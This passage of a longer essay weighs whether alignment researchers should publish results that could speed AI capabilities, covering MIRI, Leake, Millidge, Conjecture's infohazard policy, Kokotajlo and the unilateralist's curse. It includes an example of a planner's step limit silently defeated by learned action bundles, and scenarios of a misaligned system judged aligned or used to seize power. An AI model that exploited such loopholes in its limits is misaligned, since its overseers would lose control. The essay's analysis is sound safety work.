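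Soares's advice also requires researchers to notice the danger in time, but he gives no test for when a field should go private. If the field waits for a result that clearly improves capabilities, that result may already be public. A group that suddenly stops publishing also signals that it has found something, as Bostrom's point about hidden ideas implies. MIRI's own rule avoids these problems by keeping results private by default, but it also has the drawbacks of secrecy from the start.

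Later that year, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares gave a more general reason to expect capability gains to come first. He expects that anyone who saw in detail how a language model works would find a mess of hacks and coincidences. People would have to untangle that mess to aim the system properly, but doing so would also make the system more capable, because the tangle makes it inefficient and prone to mistakes. He guesses that the faults that limit its performance are easier to see than the faults in its goals. If so, each advance in understanding gives capability builders something to use before it gives alignment researchers what they need, so alignment research always lags behind.

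One commenter replied that the two jobs call for different kinds of understanding. Making a network generalise in a way that is good for people may only require knowing which architecture and training plan produce certain broad properties, whereas rewriting it as an efficient machine would require understanding its algorithms in fine detail and searching for better ones. The commenter thought it far too hasty to assume that the first job requires the second. Neither side gave a worked example.

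An understood design should have no mess in its planner or learner to clean up, so the details of Soares's argument don't apply, but his order of events might. Mayer is starting with the algorithm that infers a world model, which would be useful to almost anyone, and still has to find out how to specify a goal in terms of that model. If he completes only the first part, he will have a capability result.

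Soares no longer thought it feasible to finish the alignment work before the capability gains arrived, barring an unusually impressive theoretical breakthrough. He recommended that humanity stop building more powerful AI and look for another route to a good future, such as uploading human minds. His second choice was to make AI a science again, but only if people could keep that science from causing a disaster before they learned how to give an AI good goals.

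Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, took this view furthest in 2024, when she asked people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI. She considered nearly all of it a potential "exfohazard", meaning information that is dangerous to spread. Her test is whether a publication helps alignment more than capabilities. She thought almost nothing passes, because far more people and money go into capabilities, and because most alignment designs are only a few changes away from an unaligned one, so somebody who copies a design carelessly could build the dangerous version. She rejected the excuse that an idea is already public, because drawing attention to it can still lead more people to use it.

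She wanted researchers to talk privately with trusted colleagues but admitted that no infrastructure for this existed. She suggested that until it did, they keep their ideas to themselves, and that anyone who found this too difficult do something other than think about AI. In the discussion she appears to have made an exception for subjects such as decision theory and for some work on what goal to give an AI, as opposed to how to give it one, but this exception wouldn't cover Mayer's work on world models.

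In the most widely supported reply, leogao argued that Leake greatly underestimated how hard it is to help advance AI capabilities. In leogao's view, researchers see more ideas than they can try and don't know which are correct, so they ignore most of those that come without strong experimental evidence or a famous name. leogao also worried that people who are afraid to say things become afraid to think them.

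Another commenter supposed that ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and that they are all equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capability work, capabilities would then advance at most about 10 per cent faster. That gain would be small compared with the loss if a ban on publishing halved the speed of safety research. Leake answered that a single product of safety research can matter far more than this estimate implies, citing a training method that helped OpenAI turn its text predictors into a popular product. The commenter doubted the example. The arithmetic is a useful check on vague fears about ordinary papers, but it relies on averages, and Soares was worried about the rare insight that resembles probability theory.

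Leogao's reply is a stronger defense of publishing ideas than of publishing results. A researcher who backed leogao's main points added that someone who finds a cheap way to improve training, and confirms it in experiments, should reconsider publishing it. In Mayer's case, a sketch of how a system might learn concepts would probably go unnoticed among thousands of others, but a learner that demonstrably works would give capability researchers evidence they are short of.

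MIRI found that secrecy made researchers bolder in their thinking, while leogao, one of Leake's critics, expected it to make them timid. Both could be right, because MIRI's staff could discuss anything with colleagues, whereas a lone researcher who follows Leake's rule has nobody to talk to unless private channels exist.

### What became of MIRI's research

Soon after MIRI announced its policy, Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step would be useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. Some data now exists, but it is hard to interpret.

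In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on its new research but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that the project was moving too slowly, given how soon powerful AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others explored different directions. Most of MIRI's other research also remained private by default, although it published some theoretical work that year, including a new framework for thinking about agents and their surroundings.

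By 2022, MIRI was making a push to share more of its general thinking about AI risk, partly because Soares and Yudkowsky had fewer better uses for their time after they stopped concentrating on alignment research. A staff member explained that a good way to find a promising direction would be for hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, and advised newcomers to post their research ideas on LessWrong, a public forum popular with alignment researchers. This advice was very different in spirit from the 2018 policy, though it was for outsiders and didn't release MIRI's own withheld results.

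In 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and had found the public and politicians more receptive to its warnings than it expected. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. At least one person at MIRI disagreed and thought research was still what the institute did best. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

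The record doesn't support the conclusion that secrecy ruined the research. Soares didn't list secrecy among the possible causes of the failure. The project was also unlikely to succeed from the start, and most such projects fail whether or not anyone publishes their results.

On the other hand, he had predicted in 2018 that the policy would significantly speed up progress on net, and two years later MIRI gave up partly because progress was too slow. This counts only slightly against his prediction, because nobody knows how fast the same research would have gone in the open. He had also conceded that the policy would hurt hiring and outside feedback, which could have contributed to poor execution or let a flaw in the theory survive. MIRI's staff couldn't easily have noticed this, since they would have had to know what outside critics would have told them.

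The policy's main purpose was to stop dangerous insights from reaching capability builders, and the outcome is even weaker evidence of whether it did that. Outsiders don't know whether MIRI found any such insights. They could judge better if MIRI released the abandoned work, but under its own rule it would release only what it considered safe. If the published part looked harmless, readers would still learn very little about the rest.

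## The view that results should be published by default

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has worked at Conjecture, came into alignment fairly convinced that researchers should keep dangerous ideas secret. He changed his mind after seeing how secrecy worked in practice. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), he argued that nobody should call an idea an information hazard without strong empirical evidence on four points:

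- It advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- The field doesn't already know it.
- It is purely about capabilities and has no bearing on safety.

He objected to the overuse of secrecy, but he would still want someone who found a way to train networks a hundred times faster to keep it secret.

A commenter in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* holds a similar view of research into the internals of trained networks. The commenter thinks researchers should withhold a result if they strongly suspect it would advance capabilities, but sees no reason for general caution about the field. This view fits systems designed to be understood poorly, because their makers are looking for the working parts of a capable mind and so have reason from the start to suspect that their results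 would advance capabilities.

Millidge's conditions don't fit these designs well either. Almost any result about an understood design has some bearing on safety, so his last condition, taken literally, would allow everything to be released, including a finished world-model learner. His demand for proof at scale could also clear a world-model learner for release, because without a planner it might never beat a trained network at anything. One commenter's analogy is a world with modern aircraft in which nobody has yet invented the rocket. Early rockets don't fly because they need a fuel that doesn't exist, so a test for improvements on existing aircraft would clear every rocket part for release.

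The case for openness therefore depends on what publication achieves.

### Errors that a closed group can miss

Millidge's main argument is that a secret idea gets no criticism. He reports that people often told him they had a "super infohazardous" idea, and when he finally heard it, it had been in the public literature for years with mixed results. They had rarely searched the literature properly, since people have little reason to check whether an idea is new if they don't plan to pursue it. He adds that an apparent gap in the literature may exist because several doctoral students tried something and failed, and negative results are hard to publish. This is one person's experience, and he doesn't name the ideas.

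Research on AI systems designed to be understood needs outside criticism more than most research does. When developers say they understand a system, their claim is about their own understanding as well as the code, and they are badly placed to check it.

Take a planner that tries out sequences of at most five steps. Its makers have proved from the code that it can't exceed this limit, and they rely on the limit to keep plans short. Mayer also wants his system to discover high-level actions such as "grab object". Suppose, then, that the learner can bundle five actions into a new one and add it to the planner's list, and that later bundles can contain earlier ones. Each bundle counts as one step. After $k$ rounds of bundling, a five-step plan can contain

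$$5 \times 5^k$$

basic movements. After three rounds that is 625. The proof is still correct, but a "step" is no longer what its authors had in mind.

A closed group could miss this for years. The planner's author explained it to everyone else, so they all picture a step as one movement. Whoever wrote the bundling code confirmed that it leaves the planner unchanged. To be repeatable, the tests start from an empty world model, which has no bundles. Bundles have serial numbers instead of names, so nobody who glances at a plan will notice that action 40117 takes two minutes. An outsider who reads the code without the author's explanation might soon ask whether a learned action counts as one step.

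One such stranger is enough, so the group may not have to publish. Say each outside reader has a 2 per cent chance of asking the question. More readers also mean more chances of a leak. Conjecture calculated in its internal policy that if each person keeps a secret with 99 per cent probability, the chance that 30 people all keep it is $0.99^{30}$, or 74 per cent. Together, the two assumptions give:

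| Outside readers | Chance that someone spots the error | Chance that someone leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 30 | 45% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |

The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the group finds ten readers who each have a 20 per cent chance of spotting the error, it has an 89 per cent chance of hearing about the error and still only a 10 per cent risk of a leak. A small, well-chosen circle can therefore do most of what publication would do. But this calculation assumes that readers spot errors independently, and a group that picks its own readers will tend to pick people who think as it does, who may picture a step in the same way and so miss the same error.

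In *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a forum user called MadHatter rejects the middle option, arguing that a secret is stable only if no one, one person or everyone knows it. Conjecture drew nearly the opposite conclusion from its own arithmetic and told staff to share less. MadHatter also argues that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone knows how it works, but this is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's example of a misaligned superintelligence on GitHub.

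### Whether AI builders would use the method

A safety method protects people only if AI developers adopt it. Millidge thinks it is crucial that alignment ideas and technical work spread widely, and Dalrymple gave a similar reason in 2025 for open-sourcing ARIA's verification toolkit.

People made the argument more bluntly in a forum discussion about corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. The person who started it asked whether someone who found a way to build such an AI should publish the method. Several people said yes. One argued that a company without the method would keep building AI anyway and end up with a system it couldn't control.

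The questioner worried that a way to make AI obey its owner would work for any owner, including a dictator. One reply compared current AI policy to people in a crowded room fighting over who gets to hold a bomb, when defusing it matters more. Another suggested showing an apparent solution to a chosen group first. If the group found that it didn't work, the author would publish it. If it did work, the author would agree the next steps with the group and normally publish after a reasonable delay.

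If five companies are able to build a dangerous system, only those five need to know the method for it to be adopted. But they are also the capability builders, the group that anyone worried about advancing capabilities would most want to keep results from. The companies would also need convincing, and a company is unlikely to rebuild its product around a method whose reasoning it can't inspect. Secrecy has caused a similar problem in biosecurity, where researchers keep some dangerous details to themselves. One broadly sympathetic professor reportedly couldn't understand how they expected to solve a problem without being able to discuss its nature.

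For companies to adopt an understood design, its makers may have to share nearly all of it. A company can't add a limit on planning depth to a trained network that has no separate planner, so it would have to switch to the new design. The adoption argument is stronger for a theoretical solution to the stop-button problem, if that solution also applies to trained networks. The questioner put this first in a list of things to consider before publishing.

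### Newcomers and independent researchers

A little over four years after MIRI adopted its policy, a forum user asked whether private research had made independent safety work ineffective. The user argued that if companies keep their newest architectures secret, outsiders have to study old ones, and their findings may not carry over. For example, Anthropic made a fairly minor change to a network's architecture that significantly changed how easily people could interpret it. Outsiders will also waste time repeating safety research that companies don't publish. The user granted that interpretability researchers could still learn easy things from small models, but concluded that most of the work independent researchers can safely do is ineffective.

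The proposed remedy was a shared private space where researchers could see the private work of one or more safety organisations without taking a job there. In return, they would sign agreements not to disclose, compete or publish freely. The user admitted that academics need to publish, which leaves a much smaller pool of people, and that each new member adds some risk of a leak. Someone who had made a very similar proposal reported that it didn't seem to solve a problem that anyone he contacted had. This counts against the scheme, though the people whom secrecy excludes most are also the hardest to find and ask.

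These worries came from research on trained networks, but outsiders could be worse off with understood designs. Someone who can't see a company's latest model can at least study one whose weights are public. A student who wants to help with an understood design has no finished system to examine, and may have nothing to study if the partial results are private.

Millidge doubts that a trusted circle can fix this. He expects its members to spend their time ruling on which ideas are dangerous, and he thinks the people the field trusts today are very unlikely to have most of the insights it needs. He gives the example of Einstein, a patent clerk in Switzerland, far from the centre of physics, who could have discovered nothing if a few elite professors had kept theoretical physics to themselves. He makes the same point about AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning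 boom in 2012. If only the experts of that year had been allowed to see later advances, hardly any of the people who have since contributed could have entered the field.

Some readers thought he had the wrong picture of science. In *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a forum discussion of his essay, one commenter argued that whole fields grow from compact ideas that a few people can find, and that most of the rest is fairly straightforward application. Another gave the example of Claude Shannon, who developed information theory at Bell Labs in the 1940s. The inventors of the transistor, at the same laboratory, feared that a university group would beat them to it, but the commenter knew of no one else who was close to Shannon's central results. Others replied that putting a theory into practice is often the larger job, and that engineers would soon have found practical methods such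 as error-correcting codes without Shannon, because digital computers had just made them useful.

Mayer is looking for a general algorithm, so his project may resemble Shannon's more than a field that advances through thousands of small contributions. If so, a small group could succeed without much help from newcomers. Leaking the result would also be unusually dangerous, since one compact idea could let many others improve capabilities through routine work. But nobody knows which small group includes the right person, and publication shows the problem to people no existing group would have thought to invite.

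Publishing also helps the people who do it. A writer who worries about dangerous ideas explains in *publishing alignment research and exfohazards* that writing posts clarifies their thinking, attracts comments and gives other people something to build on. A private forum could provide much of this, and one alignment researcher has wondered about a version of LessWrong where authors choose who can read each post. But such a forum wouldn't help people the authors have never heard of. Something has to be public for them, though it needn't be the best results. A clear statement of the problem might be enough, if it came with enough early work for a stranger to show some ability. Mayer's public project description for AI Safety Camp already provides some of this.

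### Concentration of knowledge and power

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness about general AI was bad for humanity because he expected it to cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AI to seize power. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explained why he had changed his mind.

Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance that a company will train general AI before the end of the decade, and he expects it to keep the system secret for months while using it to build stronger ones. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the AI was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that it would ignite the atmosphere, and did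 calculations until they were satisfied that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo expects arguments about equally serious dangers inside an AI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned system that this small group believes is aligned. If the system is aligned, the same people may hold unprecedented power, and he thinks even well-meaning ones would be tempted to abuse it.

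Kokotajlo also came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, so announcements would hardly speed them up. He expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, just as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress didn't. One commenter asked about rival American companies, which probably can't spy on one another as well as the Soviets could. Kokotajlo's argument is weaker for those companies, because an announcement might tell them something new.

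Kokotajlo proposes much less than full publication. He would have companies report what their best internal systems can do and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to them. Companies would also publish a "safety case" explaining why they don't think they are endangering the public, and let employees criticise it openly. The weights would stay secret. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking for misalignment, though he says he isn't confident in the argument and is even less sure about the particular policies.

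There is no need to worry yet that three people at AI Safety Camp will seize power, but if a group like that succeeded, a handful of people would choose the pivotal task for everyone else. If Byrnes is right that such a system would need little computing power, they could do it without the data centres that might reveal a large company's work.

Kokotajlo's compromise would be hard to copy, however. Outsiders can test how a trained model behaves without seeing its weights or learning how the company trained it. But the safety case for an understood design is mostly an argument about its algorithms, so anyone who checks it properly has to read them and will learn a good deal about how to build the system. The makers could still tell the public that the system exists and what they intend to do with it, but they would have to restrict the algorithms to a limited group of readers. This would do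 little about the concentration of power if the makers picked the readers, though even one inspector whom they couldn't dismiss might do a lot.

### Criticism of "infohazard" as a concept

Millidge's harshest criticism is that people can gain status by claiming to have infohazardous ideas. They appear both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can challenge the claim because the idea stays hidden. He compares an infohazard to an asset that nobody can short, which ends up overpriced. He has also seen access to secrets become a mark of rank inside organisations. Leaders can defend a decision by citing reasons too dangerous to share, and cynical ones can use secrecy rules to threaten whistleblowers.

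The person who posted Millidge's essay for discussion presented it as an attack on the concept of information hazards, but agreed to change the title after a commenter pointed out that Millidge accepts that real ones exist. Yudkowsky's complaint in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022) is about the word "infohazard". He thinks it has picked up "strange and mystical connotations" because people use it for information that harms whoever hears it, as a spoiler harms someone who hasn't finished the book. He doesn't want it also used for what others call exfohazards, which he considers much more mundane, such as a better learning algorithm.

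Another forum user suggested calling such things trade secrets. People who find it preposterous that a researcher might have stumbled on something dangerous are used to firms hiding their methods from competitors. Trade secrets also go without outside scrutiny, and knowing them probably makes some people feel important, but hardly anyone treats either fact as a decisive reason for a company to publish.

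This is a good answer to the charge that secrecy is suspect in itself, but it doesn't refute Millidge's point about feedback. A company with a worthless secret recipe will eventually notice that its product doesn't sell. Millidge says alignment researchers often don't test their dangerous ideas at all, partly because colleagues look down on the capability work that a test would involve. A group that builds its world-model learner and watches it fail at Minecraft gets that feedback without publishing anything, but it gets much less feedback about safety. A planner whose five steps can cover 625 movements without its makers knowing would probably play Minecraft better because of the error, and they could easily take the high score as a sign that they understood it.

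## The view that each result should be judged separately, with a cutoff

Some researchers would rather decide whether to share each result when they have it, and decide separately for each audience. The same project could produce both of Mayer's examples, a theoretical answer to the stop-button problem and a program that learns a world model of Minecraft. A policy of keeping everything private would withhold the stop-button answer for little reason, while a policy of publishing everything would make the Minecraft program available to anyone.

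### Sorting results by kind

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a version of this view for interpretability in a 2023 post. A comment in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, evidently by Chan, says the post came out of worries on Twitter about H3, a network design that some people in AI safety saw as a capability advance resulting from interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that there is no general answer. They would weigh how easily a result advances alignment against how much someone could use it to advance capabilities. They would share work with high capability potential with a few trusted people and organisations first, and publish the rest widely.

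Understanding networks could help people improve them in three ways. A researcher studying a network may come across a change that directly makes networks better. A capability researcher may read about a finding and get a different idea from it. Or a tool may speed up ordinary engineering, because someone who can check whether a network has learned a concept can correct the network sooner.

The risk depends on the kind of work. Hobbhahn and Chan worry most about foundational insights, which could change how people design or train networks. They worry less about detection methods such as probing, which involves training a small classifier to detect a concept in a network's internal values. They see very little risk in further evidence for a known finding, such as one more "circuit" (a group of network parts that together do a recognisable job).

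This guidance is about trained networks, and most results about understood designs would fall at its risky end. The planner is already a named piece of code, so nobody needs a probe to find it, although a probe for concepts in the unlabelled world model would be useful. The algorithm that infers the world model would clearly count as a foundational insight. Someone who followed the guidance strictly would publish Mayer's stop-button theory and show most of his other work only to a small group.

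Hobbhahn and Chan also think a finding's usefulness for capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment, which would make any attempt to sort results difficult. One commenter agreed and compared neural network theory to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide into a branch for bombs and a branch for reactors. The commenter doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights help alignment more, and expected the field would often find out only years after publication.

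If a result's benefits and drawbacks were strictly proportional, judging results separately would be pointless, because the ratio would be the same for every result. But Mayer's examples suggest that the ratio varies.

One of Hobbhahn and Chan's arguments for publishing is stronger for understood designs than for interpretability. If capability gains come from understanding, the resulting systems may be easier to align than systems built through scale and trial and error. Publishing a good world-model learner might persuade some developers to stop training systems whose planning nobody can see. But Hobbhahn and Chan expect that others would quickly combine or modify more interpretable designs by trial and error, making them less interpretable again. For example, a developer could quickly try to attach Mayer's learner to an opaque trained planner.

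Two of the researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought the decision comes earlier, when researchers choose what to work on. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, argued that this choice matters much more than publication norms, since work that would do net harm if published is probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper similarly suggested that it may often be good to avoid work that is too risky to publish. This is close to Byrnes's position, but it depends on researchers knowing what they will find, and a project on world models could produce either of Mayer's examples.

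### Conjecture's three classes

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) turned such judgements into office procedure. It covered only information that could directly advance general AI, and left out anything that was merely embarrassing. The company's examples ran from code that trains networks faster to the bare fact that Conjecture was interested in a published technique for doing so. Staff had to put every project into one of three classes:

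- Secret information could go only to specific people, whose names appeared on a written list.
- Private information could go to members of stated groups, for example the staff of another alignment organisation, but not into papers or forum posts.
- Public information could go to anyone, and staff had to assume that they could never take it back.

When a project began, its leader met the "infohazard coordinator", chief executive Connor Leahy. They discussed what information the project covered, where it was already written down, who knew it and who should know it, and then they chose a class. Anyone could ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy had to justify any refusal. Staff were to make a new project secret by default if it could "conceivably" lead to capability progress.

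Every secret or private project had an access document naming the people or groups who knew about it and any details they could share more widely. To add someone to a secret project, a member consulted the leader and then gave everyone else on the list a chance to object. Leahy settled any objections and could veto a newcomer even if nobody objected. Staff were to share secrets aloud rather than in writing where possible, and anyone who deliberately leaked one would lose their job.

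To make a secret project private, all its members and the coordinator had to agree. To make a private project public, all its members had to agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve. Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as the outsiders. Anyone who wanted to move a project back to secret had to justify the change, partly because suddenly trying to hide something can draw attention to it.

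Conjecture judged whole projects, and only rarely single results, because ideas are hard to keep track of and people can remember one secret more easily than a hundred. The company accepted that this would hide more than necessary. A project like Mayer's would have started out secret, and the stop-button theory would have stayed secret along with the world-model learner unless someone made it a separate project. In effect, Conjecture had a low threshold for hiding work and a high one for releasing it, so its policy was closer to MIRI's than the three classes suggest.

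One reader complained that Conjecture had described a process without explaining how to decide whether an idea is hazardous. Conjecture partly admitted this and promised to write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months. The version of Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) on the company's website in December 2024 omits that promise and contains no such guidelines. It also omits the names of the proposed outside reviewers, though it still requires consulting some.

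Conjecture published the policy partly so that other organisations would adopt something similar. It later reported that many had voiced support but none had publicly committed to a similar policy.

Conjecture may also have no one left to apply the policy. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI. If the coordinator leaves, the website version of the policy passes the role from the chief executive down through other senior jobs, but this doesn't help once those jobs are gone. The non-disclosure agreements that Conjecture asked its staff to sign may still bind them. It isn't clear who could now approve the release of a result that has become harmless, or tell a former employee whether something is still secret.

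### Passing on what a colleague considers hazardous

An access list works inside a company, but alignment researchers also talk to people elsewhere who have very different ideas about which information is dangerous. One researcher proposed the norm that if a colleague tells you something they consider an exfohazard, you shouldn't pass it on, even if you disagree.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody knows whose picture of AI risk is most accurate. The person with the best one may look foolish to nearly everyone else. If people repeat whatever seems harmless to them, dangerous ideas will leak along with the rest, or researchers will notice this and stop talking to anyone who doesn't already agree with them.

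Without limits, the norm would let a stranger forbid you to mention something you already knew about, such as birds. The author therefore added an exception that lets you discuss an idea if you already knew it or if your own research later leads you to it. A researcher can then share an idea without making the listener more likely to spread it, except for one problem the author admits. Hearing the idea may draw the listener towards research that leads to it, and the listener may honestly believe that they found it alone.

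A commenter suggested making the exception a matter of degree. If you would have found the idea by yourself in a week, the colleague can ask for only a week of silence. This is fairer, but you would have to estimate how long it would have taken you to find something you already know, and most people would probably underestimate the time.

Another reader objected that the norm gives anyone a veto. If Alice told you about her alignment research, which she considers harmless, but Bob thought it was hazardous, you would have to keep quiet. Some people think almost everything is hazardous, so giving each of them a veto would end most discussion. The author confirmed a narrower reading, in which only the opinion of the person who told you counts, so Bob's view wouldn't stop you from discussing Alice's research. The objector accepted this but pointed out that an older, simpler rule already covers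 it: you shouldn't repeat what someone tells you if they wouldn't want you to.

The narrower norm protects confidences well enough, but it is less useful to a team that finds something together, because no member learned the result from another. If two of Mayer's three team members want to publish and the third doesn't, they need a rule for deciding, and Conjecture's rule would let the third block publication.

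### The cutoff as a rule

Neither Hobbhahn and Chan nor Conjecture specified how much benefit justifies how much risk. One way to make the cutoff explicit is to measure both in months, and to release a result to an audience if

$$B > p \times T \times h$$

Here $B$ is the safety gain from showing the result to that audience, in months of alignment progress, and $p$ is the chance that the result proves relevant to capabilities in use. If it does, release brings capabilities forward by $T$ months, and each of those months means the loss of $h$ months of alignment progress. Byrnes's comparison with alignment researchers who hibernate implies that $h$ is about 1. It would be lower if researchers ran out of useful work before powerful AI arrived.

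Suppose a group has a theory note and a striking demonstration. All the numbers below are invented, and $h$ is 1 throughout.

| Result | $B$ | $p$ | $T$ | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory note | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | Release |
| Striking demonstration | 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 3.6 | Withhold |
| The same demonstration, if others are close behind | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | Release |

The demonstration helps alignment twice as much as the note, but the group should withhold it if release would bring capabilities forward by six months. If release would bring them forward by only one month, perhaps because several capability builders are about to build the same thing, the group should publish it. The decision changes at about 1.7 months, where the harm equals the benefit. The decision about the theory note is much less sensitive, since $T$ would have to rise from two months to more than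 ten before the group should withhold it.

Under this rule, a result's importance isn't enough to decide whether to publish it. The rule also separates two disagreements that people often confuse. Leogao's point that capability researchers ignore most ideas is about $p$, while Kokotajlo's point that rivals are already racing as hard as they can is about $T$.

Judging results one at a time has a weakness, because results combine. Suppose a working world-model learner needs four ideas, and any three are useless without the fourth. A group might give each of the first three a $p$ of 0.05 and publish them all. The fourth idea is then all the public lacks to build a working learner, so its $p$ might be 0.9. The group can withhold it, but others now know the first three and will find it much easier to work out the fourth. To apply the rule properly, the group would have to count this effect when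 it released the first idea, which means guessing its later results. Soares's comparison with probability theory raises the same difficulty.

### When several groups hold the same result

Careful groups can still release too much if each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, described a situation in which several people each have the power to do something that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each judges the value of the act with some error. If the act is in fact harmful, one person who overestimates its value is enough to make it happen. When each of $N$ groups has an independent probability $q$ of making this mistake, the probability that at least one of them does so is

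$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If ten groups each independently have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing a result, the chance that at least one of them releases it is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent.

The paper gives an example from nuclear physics. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that he was clearly wrong to speak. Other scientists may have kept the same secret for the same reasons, but their silence couldn't undo his disclosure.

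A group can correct for the problem without speaking to anyone. It should ask what the result is probably worth if every other group that holds it has decided against release, because its own decision matters only in that case. It should therefore require a larger margin of benefit before releasing the result. In one of the paper's examples, the true values of possible acts and the errors in estimating them are both spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If two people could each act, each should do so only if the value seems to exceed 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

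This is enough to change the answer for the demonstration that others are about to match. Measured in months, its benefit of 1 exceeds its harm of 0.6 by only 0.4. A group that was sure nobody else had the result could release it, but if one other group has it too, both should hold back.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people often mistake the unilateralist's curse for a flaw in all collective action, when agents who reason properly about it need not fall into it. Bostrom and colleagues would largely agree, since they also describe how to correct for it. But the correction requires knowing roughly how many groups have the result, which secrecy hides.

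A vote among the groups would be better still. If ten groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error, a majority will wrongly favour release only about once in 7,000 cases. But the groups would have to find one another first, and a group that asks who else has a world-model learner reveals that it has one. The paper notes that sharing information may itself be the act in dispute. It is also generous to assume that the groups' errors are independent. If they have all read the same forum posts and make the same mistakes, the vote helps much less, though the curse is milder too. If they always err together, the chance of a wrongful release is 10 per cent however many groups there are.

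The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one person can block something good. If a project has ten members, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, Conjecture's requirement that all members agree would block a harmless and useful result 65 per cent of the time. With three members, the figure is 27 per cent. Unanimity protects against one reckless colleague but lets any timid one block publication. That tradeoff could be worthwhile when release would be catastrophic, but it makes little sense for a note on the stop-button problem.

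*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without permission, and notes that the original paper on the curse concedes that history does not bear out its advice to conform. This is a fair reason not to treat every lone publisher as a threat. It is less reassuring for a world-model learner, because the original paper also points out that the curse is worse when an act can't be undone, and a published algorithm can't be taken back.

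### Releasing part of a result

Hobbhahn and Chan describe a range of audiences for a result, whereas most of the choices so far have been between publishing it and keeping it private. Researchers can send a private document to a few people, post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put out a preprint for academics or submit to a conference. They think most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community working on similar topics. If so, sharing a result with only a few people already achieves much of $B$.

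Take the demonstration that would bring capabilities forward by six months. Whether the group should show it to a trusted circle of ten people depends almost entirely on how well the group knows them. Suppose each person keeps a secret with 99 per cent probability, and showing them the demonstration achieves half the benefit of publication. The chance of a leak is then about 10 per cent. If a leak does as much harm as publication, the expected harm falls from 3.6 months to about 0.34, which is less than the benefit of 0.5, so the group can go ahead. But if each person keeps the secret with only 95 per cent probability, the chance of a leak is 40 per cent and the expected harm is 1.4 months, so the group shouldn't go ahead.

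Once the group has shown the result to its circle, it should compare only the benefit and harm that further release would add. Publication would now bring the other half-month of benefit and more than three months of extra harm. People can easily get this wrong, because after sharing a result with friends they may feel that the harm is already done.

A group can also delay release of the whole result until it would give capability builders less of a lead. Waiting doesn't always improve the balance. If a university team would publish the same demonstration in six months anyway, waiting three months halves the head start that release gives both capability builders and alignment researchers, so the decision under the rule stays the same. Delay helps much more when the next discoverer is a company that would keep the result to itself, since alignment researchers would then still need it after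 competitors no longer did. It can also help if the group uses the time to learn what follows from the result, as Soares recommended.

For an understood design, publishing a summary without the method may be the worst of these options. Outsiders can't check the algorithms, but capability builders still learn where to look, and a demonstration can attract them even if they don't understand how it works. Summaries are more useful for failures. A summary such as "We tried to limit planning by counting steps, but learned actions made the limit ineffective" would warn other designers without giving them a planner.

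In outside review, a few people see the whole result and advise on whether to release it. Reviewers have less reason than the authors to want the result published or to believe it is world-changing. Suppose each of the ten groups in the earlier example consults three outsiders of its own, who also err 10 per cent of the time, and releases its result only if the group and at least two of the outsiders favour release. Assuming again that everyone errs independently, each group would wrongly release a result about 0.3 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so would drop from 65 per cent to about 3 per cent. Each group would still wrongly hold back a good result about one time in eight.

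| Form of release | What it does to the rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Reduces $T$, and may reduce $B$ | Does little if someone else is about to publish |
| Summary without the method | Reduces $B$ sharply, and $p$ and $T$ less | Outsiders can't check the algorithms |
| Trusted circle | Multiplies the cost by the chance of a leak | Excludes newcomers, and members may think alike |
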